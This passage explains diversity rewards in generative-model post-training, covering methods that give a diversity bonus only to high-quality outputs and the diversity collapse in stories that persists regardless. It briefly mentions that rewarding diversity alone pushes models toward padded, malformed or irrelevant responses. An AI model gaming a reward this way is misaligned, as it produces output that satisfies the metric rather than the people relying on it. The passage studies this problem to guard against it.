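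Several methods give a diversity bonus only to good outputs. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits the bonus to correct solutions and caps its size. *GARDO* (2025), which applies to image generators, rewards an unusual image only if its quality is high.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that rewarding diversity alone encourages irrelevant, malformed or padded responses. Its method gives a diversity bonus only to responses above a quality threshold set for each prompt, and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors. It measures a response's diversity by its distance from the closest other response instead of its average distance from all the others. In the four-joke example, this lowers each paraphrase's diversity from 2/3 to 0. Multiplying quality by that score would discourage the paraphrases more than the nonsense. The method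 therefore adds the bonus to an ordinary quality reward, which good but repetitive responses still receive.

These safeguards work against faults that a developer can name in advance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at two features of stories that common diversity scores don't measure directly, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Stories with different characters, settings and vocabulary can be far apart in an embedding even if they all begin the same way. Both features became more uniform even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to implicit preferences that training exploits and amplifies.
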